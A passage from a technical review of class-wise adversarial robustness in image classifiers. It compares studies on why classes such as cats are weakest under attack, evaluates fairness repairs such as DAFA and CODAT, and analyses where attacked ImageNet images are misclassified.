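| CIFAR-100 | 30.0 points | 44.0 points |
| ImageNet | 68.0 points | 78.0 points |

On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the gap between classes is small in ordinary classification and becomes large under attack, whereas on STL-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet most of the gap is already present in ordinary classification. The contrast is sharp on CIFAR-10 partly because ordinary networks do well in every class of that dataset. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the perturbation budgets differ (0.3 for MNIST, 0.007 for ImageNet and 0.031 for the rest).

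### Where the attacked images end up

The robust confusion matrices of Tian and colleagues are roughly symmetric on all six datasets. On CIFAR-10, most misclassified animals are labelled as other animals, and most misclassified vehicles as other vehicles. Confusion is especially common between cats and dogs, automobiles and trucks, and airplanes and ships. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, too, most of the confusion is between related classes. Benz and colleagues found that a ResNet56 on CIFAR-100 often confused the classes in the "people" superclass with one another but almost never with reptiles.

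Similarity between classes can't fully explain why some are weak. Benz and colleagues conclude that a class is weak when another class has very similar features, as with cats and dogs. But automobiles are the most robust class on CIFAR-10, even though they are similar to trucks and attacks often make a model classify one as the other.

An experiment by Tian and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much dogs reduce robust accuracy for cats. Under attack, their defended model labelled 200 of the 1,000 test cats as dogs. They removed every dog from the training set, retrained the model and repeated the attack. The new model classified 119 of those 200 cats correctly but still got the other 81 wrong. If nothing else changed, removing dogs would therefore raise robust accuracy for cats by about 12 percentage points. That is a large effect for one class, but less than a quarter of the 52.8-point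 gap between the best and worst classes. Dogs are the class most similar to cats, but attacks also cause many cats to be mislabelled as frogs, deer and birds.

Backgrounds also affect robustness. Tian and colleagues noticed that the cat images most resistant to attack had plain white backgrounds, so they cut out all 1,000 test cats and placed them on white. Robust accuracy for cats rose from 26.2% to 40.3%, while clean accuracy rose only from 71.0% to 74.2%. The number of attacked cats labelled as dogs fell from 254 to 136, and the number labelled as airplanes rose from 34 to 76, perhaps because many airplanes appear against a plain, pale sky. This would not work as a defence, because someone first has to know where the cat is. But it suggests that cats are vulnerable partly because they share backgrounds with other animals in the dataset.

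### Sixes and eights

In CIFAR-10, similarity in meaning is hard to separate from similarity in appearance, because cats and dogs are related and also look alike. The two are easier to separate in SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, because the 6s and 8s that attacks often make models confuse are alike only in shape.

The gaps between classes appear on SVHN too. Xu and colleagues adversarially trained a PreAct-ResNet18 on it and attacked it at 8/255. Robust error was highest for the digit 8, at 73.7%, followed by 3 at 63.4% and 6 at 62.6%. It was lowest for 1, at 38.8%. As with cats, the two digits with the highest robust error also had the highest clean error after ordinary training, at 6.1% for 8 and 5.8% for 3.

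So shape alone can produce a pattern like the one on CIFAR-10, where similar classes are often confused with each other and have weak robustness. The attack may be exploiting only the similar outlines, fur and surroundings of cats and dogs, not the fact that both are animals. Class frequency may also affect robustness on SVHN, because its classes, unlike those of CIFAR-10, are unequal in size, and 1 is the most common digit. But frequency cannot explain the whole ranking, because 0 is rarer than 3 and had a much lower robust error, 47.2%.

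### Whether the ranking holds across attacks and defences

Tian and colleagues claim that cats are always the most vulnerable class and automobiles always the most robust. To test this, they trained a WideResNet-32-10 with each of four defences: the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and three variants of it called TRADES, MART and HE. TRADES penalises differences between a model's outputs on clean and attacked copies of an image, MART puts more weight on images the model gets wrong, and HE normalises the network's features and weights. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD.

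| Class | Standard | TRADES | MART | HE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63.8% | 67.8% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| Automobile | 71.6% | 80.6% | 78.0% | 79.3% |
| Bird | 39.1% | 37.8% | 45.1% | 41.0% |
| Cat | 25.3% | 29.4% | 35.4% | 34.5% |
| Deer | 36.7% | 40.6% | 37.7% | 47.9% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 43.9% | 43.5% | 51.5% |
| Frog | 57.4% | 59.3% | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 70.5% |
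| Ship | 63.1% | 71.8% | 76.3% | 76.9% |
| Truck | 66.8% | 65.6% | 69.5% | 73.2% |
| All classes | 52.1% | 56.3% | 58.2% | 60.7% |

They also ran four more attacks: FGSM, one that works on the gap between class scores, a transfer attack, and a black-box attack that only queries the model. That makes 20 combinations of attack and defence, and the claim holds in all of them, though only narrowly in two. Cats were half a point below birds under the score-gap attack on TRADES, a difference of one image in a sample of 200 per class. Automobiles led ships by 0.1 points under the transfer attack on the standard model.

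The order of the other classes is much less stable. Birds are second-weakest in nine combinations, deer in five and dogs in five, and deer and dogs tie in the remaining one. Birds, cats, deer and dogs are the four weakest classes in every combination except the query attack on TRADES, which left fewer frogs than dogs correctly classified. Horses are sometimes more robust than airplanes.

The 20 combinations are not independent tests, because all four defences are forms of adversarial training, applied to the same architecture and photographs. Benz and colleagues tried a wider range of architectures, though mostly with ordinary training and clean images. For each model, they measured how far each class's accuracy was above or below the model's average, then compared these patterns between models by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns. On CIFAR-10, the similarity was above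 0.93 for every pair of architectures. Changing the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) also made little difference, with similarities above 0.97. Together with the results of Tian and colleagues, this suggests that which classes are weak depends mostly on the dataset.

Which class is weakest also depends on the kind of disturbance. Benz and colleagues tested a ResNet56 on images with blur, fog, frost and other natural corruptions, and dogs replaced cats as the weakest class under most of them. Under random noise, the network's accuracy on frogs looked unusually good, but only because it overused the frog label, giving it to many images of other classes as well.

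### Stronger attacks and the weakest classes

The gap also grows with the strength of the attack. Against the standard model, replacing FGSM with PGD lowered robust accuracy by 16.2 points for cats and 9.6 for automobiles. The two classes were 19.4 points apart under the weaker transfer attack, compared with 46.3 under PGD. Tian and colleagues suggest this is because more images from the weak classes lie close to a decision boundary, where a more thorough search is more likely to find an adversarial example.

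They used this idea to build Temperature-PGD, the strengthened PGD mentioned earlier, which rescales the model's scores before computing the gradient. For example, a model might score a picture of a cat 1 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. "Dog" then gets only 22% of the probability assigned to wrong labels, so the gradient mixes a push toward "dog" with weaker pushes toward the other classes. Multiplying all the scores by 5 raises that share to 87%, and the gradient then points almost directly toward "dog".

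The table gives the change in robust accuracy, in percentage points, when Temperature-PGD replaces ordinary PGD.

| Defence | Scores multiplied by | All classes | Automobile | Bird | Cat | Deer | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −2.8 | −0.1 |
| TRADES | 5 | −1.7 | −0.6 | −1.1 | −3.2 | −5.0 | −0.9 |
| MART | 5 | −3.9 | −0.9 | −3.6 | −9.1 | −10.2 | −2.0 |
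| HE | 50 | −10.3 | −7.5 | −7.7 | −16.9 | −24.9 | −9.9 |

Tian and colleagues take this as evidence that stronger attacks reduce robustness further mainly in vulnerable classes. The drop was larger than average for deer under all four defences and for cats under three. But Tian and colleagues define a vulnerable class as one with below-average robustness, which includes birds and dogs, and the drop for those two never exceeded the average. A better predictor is how evenly a model spreads its probabilities across classes, which they also measured. The spread was most even for deer, followed by cats, and ordinary PGD has the most trouble finding a direction of attack for these classes.

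A weak attack makes the gap between classes look smaller than it is. Under ordinary PGD, the HE model appeared to classify 47.9% of deer correctly, a higher share than for birds. Under Temperature-PGD, it classified 23.0% of deer correctly, compared with 33.3% of birds.

### Newer models

Class-wise results for recent models are scarce. Nobody seems to have published results by class for the models that now lead RobustBench, and the leaderboard results that Bunzel collected in 2026 are averages over all classes.

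*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports new measurements under AutoAttack, though on an old architecture. A ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training at 8/255 had an average robust accuracy of 47.0% and a worst-class robust accuracy of 18.8%. With TRADES, the figures were 49.5% and 24.5%. The worst class is presumably cats, since its clean accuracy after standard adversarial training was 65.4%, almost the same as the 65.2% that Xu and colleagues measured for cats. The gap between classes had therefore not shrunk by 2025 for small networks trained in the usual way.

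Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, compared the robustness of the classes in 17 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ2 norm. Most of the models date from 2019 to 2021. Cats were the least robust class in 13 models and dogs in the other four. Automobiles were the most robust in ten, horses in five and trucks in two. At first sight, these exceptions contradict the claim of Tian and colleagues that cats are always the least robust class and automobiles the most robust.

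However, Shah and colleagues scored the models without attacking them. Their score converts the gap between a model's confidence in the right label and its confidence in the top wrong one into a lower bound on the ℓ2 change needed to fool it. This bound can be very loose for a model with low confidence. Two of the 17 models have nearly equal robust accuracies on the leaderboard, 73.66% and 72.91%, but scores of 0.105 and 0.488. When a model scores low on every class, one class can come last because the model is less confident about it, even if that class is no easier to attack.

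Shah and colleagues also report that models with higher overall scores have larger gaps between their best and worst classes. If the same is true of survival under attack, cats might be falling further behind other classes as leaderboard scores rise. But part of the trend is built into the measure, because a model whose scores are all close to zero cannot have a large gap. The researchers also calculate a Gini coefficient, which measures inequality relative to the average score, and it mostly falls as the overall score rises.

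The models that now lead RobustBench on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm have robust accuracies above 73%. They probably do better on cats than the models of 2021 did, though a smaller gap between cats and the other classes could remain. If their robust error on cats were still 82.7%, cats would account for about a third of all their errors under attack, compared with 15% for the network that Xu and colleagues trained.

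## Why similar classes fare worst under adversarial training, and attempts to repair it

Adversarial training protects automobiles much better than cats. Xu and colleagues attribute this gap to the spread of a class, meaning how much its images vary, while Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *DAFA*, attribute it to a class's closeness to other classes. If wide spread makes cats hard to protect, a trainer can simply give cats more weight, but if the cause is their closeness to dogs and deer, the trainer should also give those two classes less weight and leave the weight on trucks unchanged.

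### The spread of a class

Xu and colleagues study two equally common classes of artificial data, where each input is a list of d numbers. In class +1, every number has mean η and standard deviation Kσ. In class −1, every number has mean −η and standard deviation σ. K is greater than 1, so class +1 is more spread out. (The paper describes K as a ratio of variances, but in its formulas K is a ratio of standard deviations.) The best linear classifier weights all d numbers equally, so only the position of the boundary is left to choose.

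Their first theorem gives the errors of the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on clean data:

error of class −1 = Φ( A − K√(A² + q) )

error of class +1 = Φ( −KA + √(A² + q) )

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, A is 2√d·η / ((K² − 1)σ), and q is 2 ln K / (K² − 1). Because q is positive, the wider class always has the larger error.

The second theorem covers the classifier with the lowest robust error. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can shift every number by ε toward the other class, so robust training amounts to ordinary training on classes whose means are only η − ε from zero. Write B for A with η − ε in place of η. The clean errors of the robust classifier are then

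error of class −1 = Φ( B − K√(B² + q) − √d·ε/σ )

error of class +1 = Φ( −KB + √(B² + q) − √d·ε/(Kσ) )

A corollary compares the two classifiers. Robust training raises the clean error of the wider class and lowers that of the narrower one.

In a one-dimensional example, the narrow class has mean −2 and variance 1, and the wide class has mean 2 and variance 4. The best boundary for clean data is at about −0.34. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 moves it to about −0.08, toward the wide class.

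| Boundary | Narrow class, clean error | Wide class, clean error | Narrow class, robust error | Wide class, robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (ordinary) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| −0.08 (robust) | 2.8% | 14.9% | 7.8% | 21.5% |

The best boundary lies where the two density curves cross, and it moves under attack because the narrow class has the steeper curve. When the attacker pushes both classes inward by 0.5, the density of the narrow class at the old boundary doubles, while that of the wide class rises by only 30%. Giving the narrow class more of the space near the boundary then reduces average robust error, but only from 15.1% to 14.6%, and it raises the error of the wide class.

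Xu and colleagues chose this model so that average clean accuracy would barely change, because they wanted to show that robust training can widen a gap between classes even without a general loss of accuracy. They saw the same shift of the boundary when they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on simulated two-dimensional data. But the model matches CIFAR-10 only partly. By the corollary, robust training should reduce clean error on the easy class, but clean error on automobiles more than tripled. In the example, robust training also leaves the wide class more exposed to attack, but on CIFAR-10 it raised robust accuracy on cats from zero to 17%. A real network can learn to rely on different features, while this model allows only a shift of the boundary.

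### The distance to other classes

Lee and colleagues use nearly the same model but vary the distance between the classes by moving the mean of the narrow class from −η to −αη. They prove that as α grows, the wide class's error and the gap in error between the two classes both fall. Both results hold for clean errors after ordinary training and for robust errors after robust training. They also prove that this gap grows more under attack when the classes are closer together, provided that the distance between them is still large compared with their spread.

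In the example above, the means are 4 apart. With the best boundary for each condition, the gap between the classes is 7.3 points on clean data and 13.6 points under attack. If the narrow class moves to −4, so that the means are 6 apart, the gaps shrink to 1.6 and 3.6 points.

These theorems still rely on spread as well as distance, because they assume that one class is wider than the other. If both classes are equally wide, their errors are equal at any distance. The formulas depend on the ratio of distance to spread, so doubling the spread of both classes has the same effect on clean errors as halving the distance between them.

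With three classes, however, differences in distance alone can make one class harder than the others. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with three equally wide classes in a row, where the middle one is the hardest. Suppose that all three have variance 1 and that their means are −5, 0 and 3. The best boundaries lie halfway between neighbours, and the clean errors are 0.6%, 7.3% and 6.7%. With an attack budget of 0.5, the robust errors are 2.3%, 18.1% and 15.9%. The middle class does worst because its inputs can cross a boundary on either side. The difference between its error and that of the most distant class grows from 6.7 to 15.9 points under attack, even though the boundaries have not moved.

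### Whether the evidence separates spread from distance

The best evidence that the distance between classes matters comes from two five-class networks that Lee and colleagues trained on parts of CIFAR-10. One classified cats, horses, deer, dogs and birds, and the other classified cats, airplanes, ships, trucks and automobiles. Cats had the lowest robust accuracy of the five classes in the first network and the highest in the second. Both networks used the same cat images, so the spread of those images cannot explain the difference.

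They also trained networks to tell birds from one other class at a time: deer, horses or trucks. They picked these three because networks separate them from one another about equally well, which suggests that none is much harder than the others. Deer are closest to birds and trucks are furthest, measured inside a network trained with the TRADES variant of adversarial training. Accuracy on birds rose with distance, both for ordinary networks on clean images and for defended networks under PGD, and the accuracy gap between birds and the other class shrank. These results agree with the theorems, but three pairs are a small sample.

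Lee and colleagues compared all ten classes in a TRADES network. They averaged each class's features from the layer just before the class scores to find its centre, then measured the distances between centres and the spread around each one. Classes with a greater average distance to the others had higher robust accuracy, while spread showed no apparent relation to accuracy. Average distance may also explain why automobiles do well despite resembling trucks, since trucks are their only close neighbour and cats have several.

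This comparison is weaker than it looks because the distances come from the same network whose mistakes they are meant to explain. A network that confuses cats with dogs will tend to place the centres of the two classes close together, whatever causes the confusion. The measured spread has the same problem, since training can squeeze a varied class into a compact group of features. Measuring distances between images in raw pixels would avoid this because those distances don't depend on any network.

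*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* partly avoids the circularity by mapping the features of a network that had only ordinary training. On the map, cats lie near dogs, birds and deer and far from automobiles and trucks, so these animal classes are close before any adversarial training. The paper calls this "semantic" distance, but the map shows how similar the classes' features are in the network, which need not match how similar the classes are in meaning. Reducing the features to two dimensions also distorts the longer distances, as the paper notes in a footnote.

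Separating the two explanations requires changing each property while holding the other fixed. The five-class experiment did this for distance. A similar test for spread would keep all ten classes but make the cats more uniform, for instance by using a single breed photographed from one angle. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues tried this, so the evidence shows that closeness matters but does not rule out that spread matters too.

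### Fair Robust Learning

Xu and colleagues' own repair, Fair Robust Learning, splits the robust error of each class into its clean error and its boundary error, the share of images that the network classifies correctly until an attack changes the answer. For cats, the robust error of 82.7% consists of 34.8 points of clean error and 47.9 points of boundary error. Neither part may exceed its average over all classes by more than a set margin, such as 5 points.

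The method starts from a network that has already been adversarially trained. It measures both errors for each class on 300 held-out images, increases the weight of any class that exceeds a limit, trains some more and measures again.

Extra weight worked for clean errors but not for boundary errors. When Xu and colleagues raised the weight on deer's boundary error to up to 4.5 times that of the other classes, the boundary error fell but deer's clean error rose. They therefore also used a larger perturbation budget, up to 16/255, when training on classes with high boundary error. For deer, this lowered the boundary error without raising the clean error.

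The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a PreAct-ResNet18 under PGD at 8/255, with error rates converted to accuracies and the limit set at 5 points.

| Training | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy | Worst-class clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 43.6% | 17.3% | 66.2% |
| TRADES, strong setting | 50.7% | 22.4% | 60.9% |
| Fair Robust Learning, weights only | 42.4% | 26.7% | 77.5% |
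| Fair Robust Learning, budgets only | 48.1% | 24.5% | 75.1% |
| Fair Robust Learning, both | 47.3% | 30.5% | 73.2% |

With both tools, the worst class gained 13.2 points over standard adversarial training and the average rose by 3.7. The average probably rose mainly because training used a larger budget for some classes, not because it balanced them. A larger budget usually makes a network more robust but less accurate on clean images, and average clean accuracy did fall by 1.5 points. Compared with the strong setting of TRADES, the worst class was 8.1 points higher and the average was 3.4 points lower.

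### DAFA: taking weight from the neighbours

Lee and colleagues object that such repairs mostly hold back the easy classes. On CIFAR-10 those are largely vehicles, and attacked cats are seldom misclassified as vehicles. In the example with three classes in a row, the distant class accounts for only 0.6 points of the middle class's 7.3% clean error, so moving the boundary on that side can gain at most 0.6 points. Moving the near boundary from 1.5 to 1.7 gains 2.2 points.

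Their method, Distance-Aware Fair Adversarial training or DAFA, therefore moves weight between classes in proportion to how often the network confuses them. It trains with TRADES for 70 epochs and records p_i(j), the average probability that the network gives to label j on attacked images of class i. For each pair of classes, it then shifts weight from the easier class to the harder one:

amount shifted = λ · p_hard(easy) · p_easy(easy)

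Every class starts with a weight of 1, and λ sets the overall strength of the shifts in weight. Suppose the network labels attacked cats "dog" with probability 0.25 and "automobile" with probability 0.02, and labels dogs correctly with probability 0.45 and automobiles with probability 0.75. With λ = 1, a weight of 0.11 moves from dogs to cats and 0.015 from automobiles to cats. For the remaining epochs, the weight of a class multiplies both its clean loss and its training budget. Without other shifts, the network would train on cats with a budget of about 9/255 and on dogs with about 7/255.

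Lee and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with adaptive auto attack (A³), a strong attack that chooses its starting points adaptively and gives up on images that seem too hard to break. A³ is different from AutoAttack, the attack RobustBench uses. Averaged over three training runs, worst-class robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 21.31% to 30.53%, while robust accuracy over all classes fell from 49.80% to 49.05%. On a larger WideResNet-28, worst-class accuracy rose from 26.24% to 34.24% and accuracy over all classes fell from 53.95% to 52.99%.

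Most of the gain comes from the loss weights. Worst-class accuracy was 28.10% with the weights alone and 23.64% with the budgets alone. When Lee and colleagues applied the method to standard adversarial training instead of TRADES, the budgets lowered worst-class accuracy from 18.27% to 15.24%. They suggest this is because standard adversarial training uses only attacked images. If a class has a large budget, its attacked copies lie far from the originals, and the model can assign the region around the clean images to a third class. In support of this, worst-class accuracy improved by about 2 points when they repeated the test with a training method that also covers the region between each clean image and its attacked copy.

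### Class optimal distribution training

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* uses class optimal distribution adversarial training (CODAT), which finds the mixture of classes that would give the network the highest loss, within a limit c on how far the mixture may depart from equal shares, and then trains on that mixture. The method comes from distributionally robust optimization, which trains for the worst case among a range of possible data distributions, in this case the different mixtures of classes. It does not use the similarity between classes.

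With n classes, let R_k be the average loss on attacked images of class k, R̄ the mean of these losses and V their variance. The worst mixture gives class k the weight

p_k = (1/n) · [ 1 + √(c/V) · (R_k − R̄) ]

and the loss on that mixture is R̄ + √(cV). The method therefore minimises the average loss plus a penalty on differences between classes. Suppose that nine classes have a loss of 1 and cats have a loss of 2. With c = 0.3, the setting used for ResNet-18, cats get 26% of the weight instead of 10%, and every other class gets about 8%.

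The derivation has a gap because the formula allows negative weights. For the larger WideResNet-34-10, where c is 0.8, any class whose loss is more than 1.12 standard deviations below the mean gets a negative weight, and training would push the network to do worse on that class. Networks do so much better on automobiles than on cats that this could easily happen on CIFAR-10.

Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 trained with CODAT had a worst-class robust accuracy of 32.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 18.8% for standard adversarial training and 24.5% for TRADES. With the WideResNet, the worst class reached 33.4%, compared with 22.3% and 27.7%.

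A method that ignores similarity can therefore also greatly improve accuracy on the worst class. DAFA's success is weak evidence for Lee and colleagues' explanation of the gap, because giving hard classes more weight helps regardless of why they are hard.

### What the average loses when the worst class gains

In the Gaussian model, robust training already puts the boundary where the average robust error is lowest, so moving it in either direction raises the average. In the one-dimensional example, moving the boundary from −0.08 to −0.5 gives both classes a robust error of 15.9%. The wide class's error falls by 5.6 percentage points, and the average rises by 1.2. The first part of such a move barely raises the average, because the curve of average error is flat at its lowest point.

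DAFA's results on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern as its strength, λ, increases.

| λ | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (TRADES) | 49.80% | 21.31% |
| 0.5 | 49.52% | 26.07% |
| 1.0 | 49.05% | 30.53% |
| 1.5 | 48.36% | 32.00% |
| 2.0 | 47.39% | 29.27% |

The first step gains 4.8 points for the worst class and costs 0.3 on average. The last step lowers both.

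Averaging over ten classes also makes the drop in the other classes' accuracy look small. At λ = 1, the average fell by 0.75 points, which is 7.5 points summed over the classes. If cats were the worst class throughout and gained 9.2 points, the other nine lost about 17 points in total, or nearly 2 each. That is more than the average suggests, but the trade still seems good for anyone who needs every class to work.

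The apparent trade-off also depends on the baseline. The next table gives the CIFAR-10 results under strong attacks, all for ResNet-18 or the closely related PreAct-ResNet18. The A³ results come from Lee and colleagues, and the AutoAttack results come from *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*.

| Repair | Attack | Baseline | Average robust accuracy | Worst-class robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
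| Fair Robust Learning | A³ | TRADES | 49.80% → 44.68% | 21.31% → 25.84% |
| DAFA | A³ | TRADES | 49.80% → 49.05% | 21.31% → 30.53% |
| Fair Robust Learning | AutoAttack | Standard | 47.01% → 46.09% | 18.80% → 26.40% |
| CODAT | AutoAttack | Standard | 47.01% → 46.57% | 18.80% → 32.30% |
| CODAT | AutoAttack | TRADES | 49.52% → 46.57% | 24.50% → 32.30% |

CODAT seems to lose almost no average robust accuracy compared with standard adversarial training, but it loses 3 points compared with TRADES. Xu and colleagues reported a higher average for Fair Robust Learning under PGD, but that improvement does not appear here under either attack.

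A weak attack can make a repair look better than it is. CFOL, an older method that concentrates training on whichever class is doing worst, had a worst-class accuracy of 32.3% under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 28.5% for TRADES. Under AutoAttack, which is stronger, CFOL's worst-class accuracy fell to 22.1%, below the 24.5% for TRADES.

These papers do not compare DAFA and CODAT directly, but both methods were tested against WAT, another method that focuses on the worst class. DAFA beat WAT by 2.0 points on the worst class and 2.8 on average, while CODAT beat it by 1.4 on the worst class and was 0.2 behind on average. These results slightly favour DAFA, especially on average, but the differences are too small to mean much. Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so a class accuracy near 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone. The two papers' TRADES baselines also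 differ by 3 points on the worst class, which is more than either method's lead over WAT.

On CIFAR-100, the repairs have barely helped the worst class. DAFA raised its accuracy from 1.33% to 2.33%, and CODAT from 1% to 2%. Each class has 100 test images, so each gain is one image. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* measures how much the worst class gains for each loss in the average, and on this measure CODAT still scores higher on CIFAR-100 (2.81) than on CIFAR-10 (2.03). The measure uses relative changes, so going from one image to two counts as a doubling.

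### When the classes also differ in size

All the repairs described so far assume that each class has about the same number of training images. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min et al., 2026) deals with long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have most of the images and the rest have few. Models trained on such datasets tend to mislabel attacked images from the rare classes as a common class, particularly one that looks similar.

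Their method attacks part of the training set at intervals and records how robust each class is, where its misclassified images go and where its features lie. Less robust classes get more weight, and the network also faces a stronger penalty if its outputs on their clean and attacked copies differ. The method then scores every ordered pair of classes, from a true class i to a wrong label j:

score(i → j) = P_ij · √(n_j / n_max) / distance(i, j)

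P_ij is the share of attacked images of class i that receive label j, n_j is the number of training images in class j, n_max is the number in the largest class, and the distance is between the centres of the two classes in the network's features. If attacked cat images are labelled dog and frog equally often, and both classes are equally far from cats, then having four times as many training images of dogs as of frogs makes the score for dogs twice as high. For the highest-scoring wrong labels of each class, an extra loss term pushes the network's score for the correct label above its score for the wrong one by a set margin.

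Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier methods, including DAFA, for treating each class in isolation and ignoring which classes its images are mistaken for. This is not quite fair to DAFA, which uses that information to set its weights. But DAFA reduces the information to one number per class, so it cannot strengthen the boundary between cats and dogs without also affecting the boundary between cats and frogs.

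They report average accuracy over the rare classes, which is not comparable with the worst-class figures above. The table shows robust accuracy on the long-tailed version of CIFAR-10. RoBal is an earlier method for long-tailed data that adjusts the class scores.

| Training | All classes | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 26.28% | 13.19% |
| Standard with DAFA | 30.51% | 21.26% |
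| RoBal | 33.47% | 26.71% |
| Standard with confusion-geometry rebalancing | 35.31% | 27.93% |

Here the average improves along with the weak classes, because standard training on such data favours the common classes so heavily that correcting the imbalance helps overall. The lead over RoBal is 1.8 points on all classes and 1.2 on the rare ones, but only 0.2 and 0.1 on the long-tailed CIFAR-100.

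Part of the improvement over standard training must also come from components unrelated to similarity. The method corrects the class scores for the number of training images per class and gives rarer classes larger training budgets, an idea taken from RobustLT. RobustLT alone raised accuracy on the rare classes to 18.60%, and a method that only corrects for class size raised it to 22.75%.

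## Which wrong classes attacked ImageNet images land in

An attacked ImageNet image can receive any of 999 wrong labels, but in experiments by Ozbulak and colleagues, most images received one of the four that the model had ranked second to fifth for the unaltered image. The model usually mislabeled a dog as another breed of dog. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed such mistakes in 2016, and Tian and colleagues saw the same tendency in an adversarially trained ImageNet model.

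### How Ozbulak and colleagues made the attacked images

The study used seven networks without any defence. Five were convolutional networks (AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121), which scan an image with small filters. The other two, ViT-Base and ViT-Large, were vision transformers, a newer design that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. The study kept the 19,025 of 50,000 validation images that all seven networks labelled correctly.

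Each attack was computed on one of seven networks and tried on the other six, so every success was a transfer. One attack was PGD with 50 steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 38/255. The other was the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for a small ℓ2 change that raises a chosen class's score above all the others by a set margin. Seven networks form 42 ordered pairs, so the two attacks made 84 transfer attempts per image. About 18% of these attempts succeeded, producing 173,549 adversarial examples from PGD and 115,695 from Carlini-Wagner, or 289,244 in total.

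These images came from an earlier study by Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*. For each image, they drew a wrong class at random as the target and, if the attack failed, drew another, up to five times. After every step, they checked the labels the other six networks gave, and they saved the examples with the smallest changes.

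The clustering of wrong labels among similar classes is more striking because the attack's targets were chosen at random. If the second network had predicted the target class, only about 13% of attacked dog images would have been labeled as another canine.

Saving the smallest change has the opposite effect. The saved image has usually only just left the correct class in the second network, so its new label is likely to be a nearby class. DeepFool similarly stops at the first boundary. A larger change might have moved the same image into a less similar class, but these counts would not include that.

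### Four labels out of 999

In the table of Ozbulak and colleagues, 71.1% of the adversarial examples received a label from the second network's top five for the original image, and 59.6% received one from its top three. The correct label ranks first, so the top five contains only four wrong labels and the top three only two. If the wrong labels had been spread evenly over all 999 wrong classes, the shares would have been 0.4% and 0.2%. The paper's text gives the top-five count as 215,717, or about 71%, but 215,717 is 74.6% of the total. The table's 71.1% corresponds to about 205,700 examples.

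The top-five share was nearly the same for the two attacks, 71.5% for PGD and 70.5% for Carlini-Wagner, but it varied much more between networks. For pictures of organisms, it was 86.8% when AlexNet received the attacked image, 62.0% for ViT-Large and 55.6% for ViT-Base. AlexNet was the oldest of the seven networks and the transformers were the newest, so the overall figure may be too high for later models.

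An image is also easier to attack when its second-highest class probability is close to its highest. In the earlier study, Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest probability for each unaltered image by the highest. PGD examples computed on DenseNet-121 fooled ResNet-50 69.2% of the time for the tenth of images with the largest ratios, and 7.4% of the time for the tenth with the smallest.

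### Groups of classes and a chance baseline

Ozbulak and colleagues then grouped the classes by their place in WordNet and counted how often the wrong label was in the same group as the true one. They acknowledge that larger groups naturally have higher shares of these same-group labels, but give no baseline. The table below adds the share we would expect if the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other 999 classes. For an image of a canine, for example, 129 of those classes are also canines, which gives 12.9%. The last column gives the number of adversarial examples per original image.

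| Group | Classes | Stayed in group | Even spread | Ratio | Examples per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisms | 410 | 90.0% | 40.9% | 2.2 | 15.7 |
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 6.6 | 21.3 |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 12 | 11.6 |
| Snakes | 17 | 53.1% | 1.6% | 33 | 14.4 |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 43 | 12.2 |
| Artefacts | 522 | 89.3% | 52.2% | 1.7 | 14.3 |
| Devices | 125 | 33.7% | 12.4% | 2.7 | 12.9 |
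| Clothing | 49 | 38.8% | 4.8% | 8.1 | 17.9 |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 14 | 10.6 |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 1.5 | 12.8 |

Different groups stand out when the shares are compared with chance. Canines have a much higher share than felines, but there are ten times as many canine classes. An attacked image of a feline was 43 times as likely as chance to be classified as another feline, compared with 6.6 times for canines. Chance alone would give 40.9% for organisms, which makes their 90.0% less impressive.

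An even spread is a crude baseline, since a network may overuse some labels whatever the picture shows. If a network labelled most attacked images as dogs, for instance, attacked dogs would often stay dogs for that reason alone. But the artefact row shows that, across the seven networks, 89.3% of attacked artefacts received another artefact label, so at most 10.7% can have become dogs. The 84.6% for canines must therefore come mostly from something about the dog pictures themselves.

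### Why the pattern is weaker among artefacts

Groups of similar size allow a fairer comparison between organisms and artefacts. Among attacked images, 84.6% of canines (130 classes) stayed in their group, compared with 33.7% of devices (125 classes). The shares were 51.3% for felines (13 classes) and 1.6% for mechanisms (12 classes).

Part of this difference probably comes from how WordNet forms its groups. "Device" includes musical instruments, weapons and machines, which have little in common visually. Wheeled vehicles look more alike, and they stayed in their group 58.6% of the time. The top-five shares, which do not depend on WordNet, support this explanation because they varied much less than the shares that stayed in the group. They were 75.7% for canines, 68.7% for devices and 63.8% for mechanisms. Attacked mechanisms therefore usually landed in a class that was already among the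 network's top five, but almost never in another mechanism class.

### How much the dogs raise the success rate

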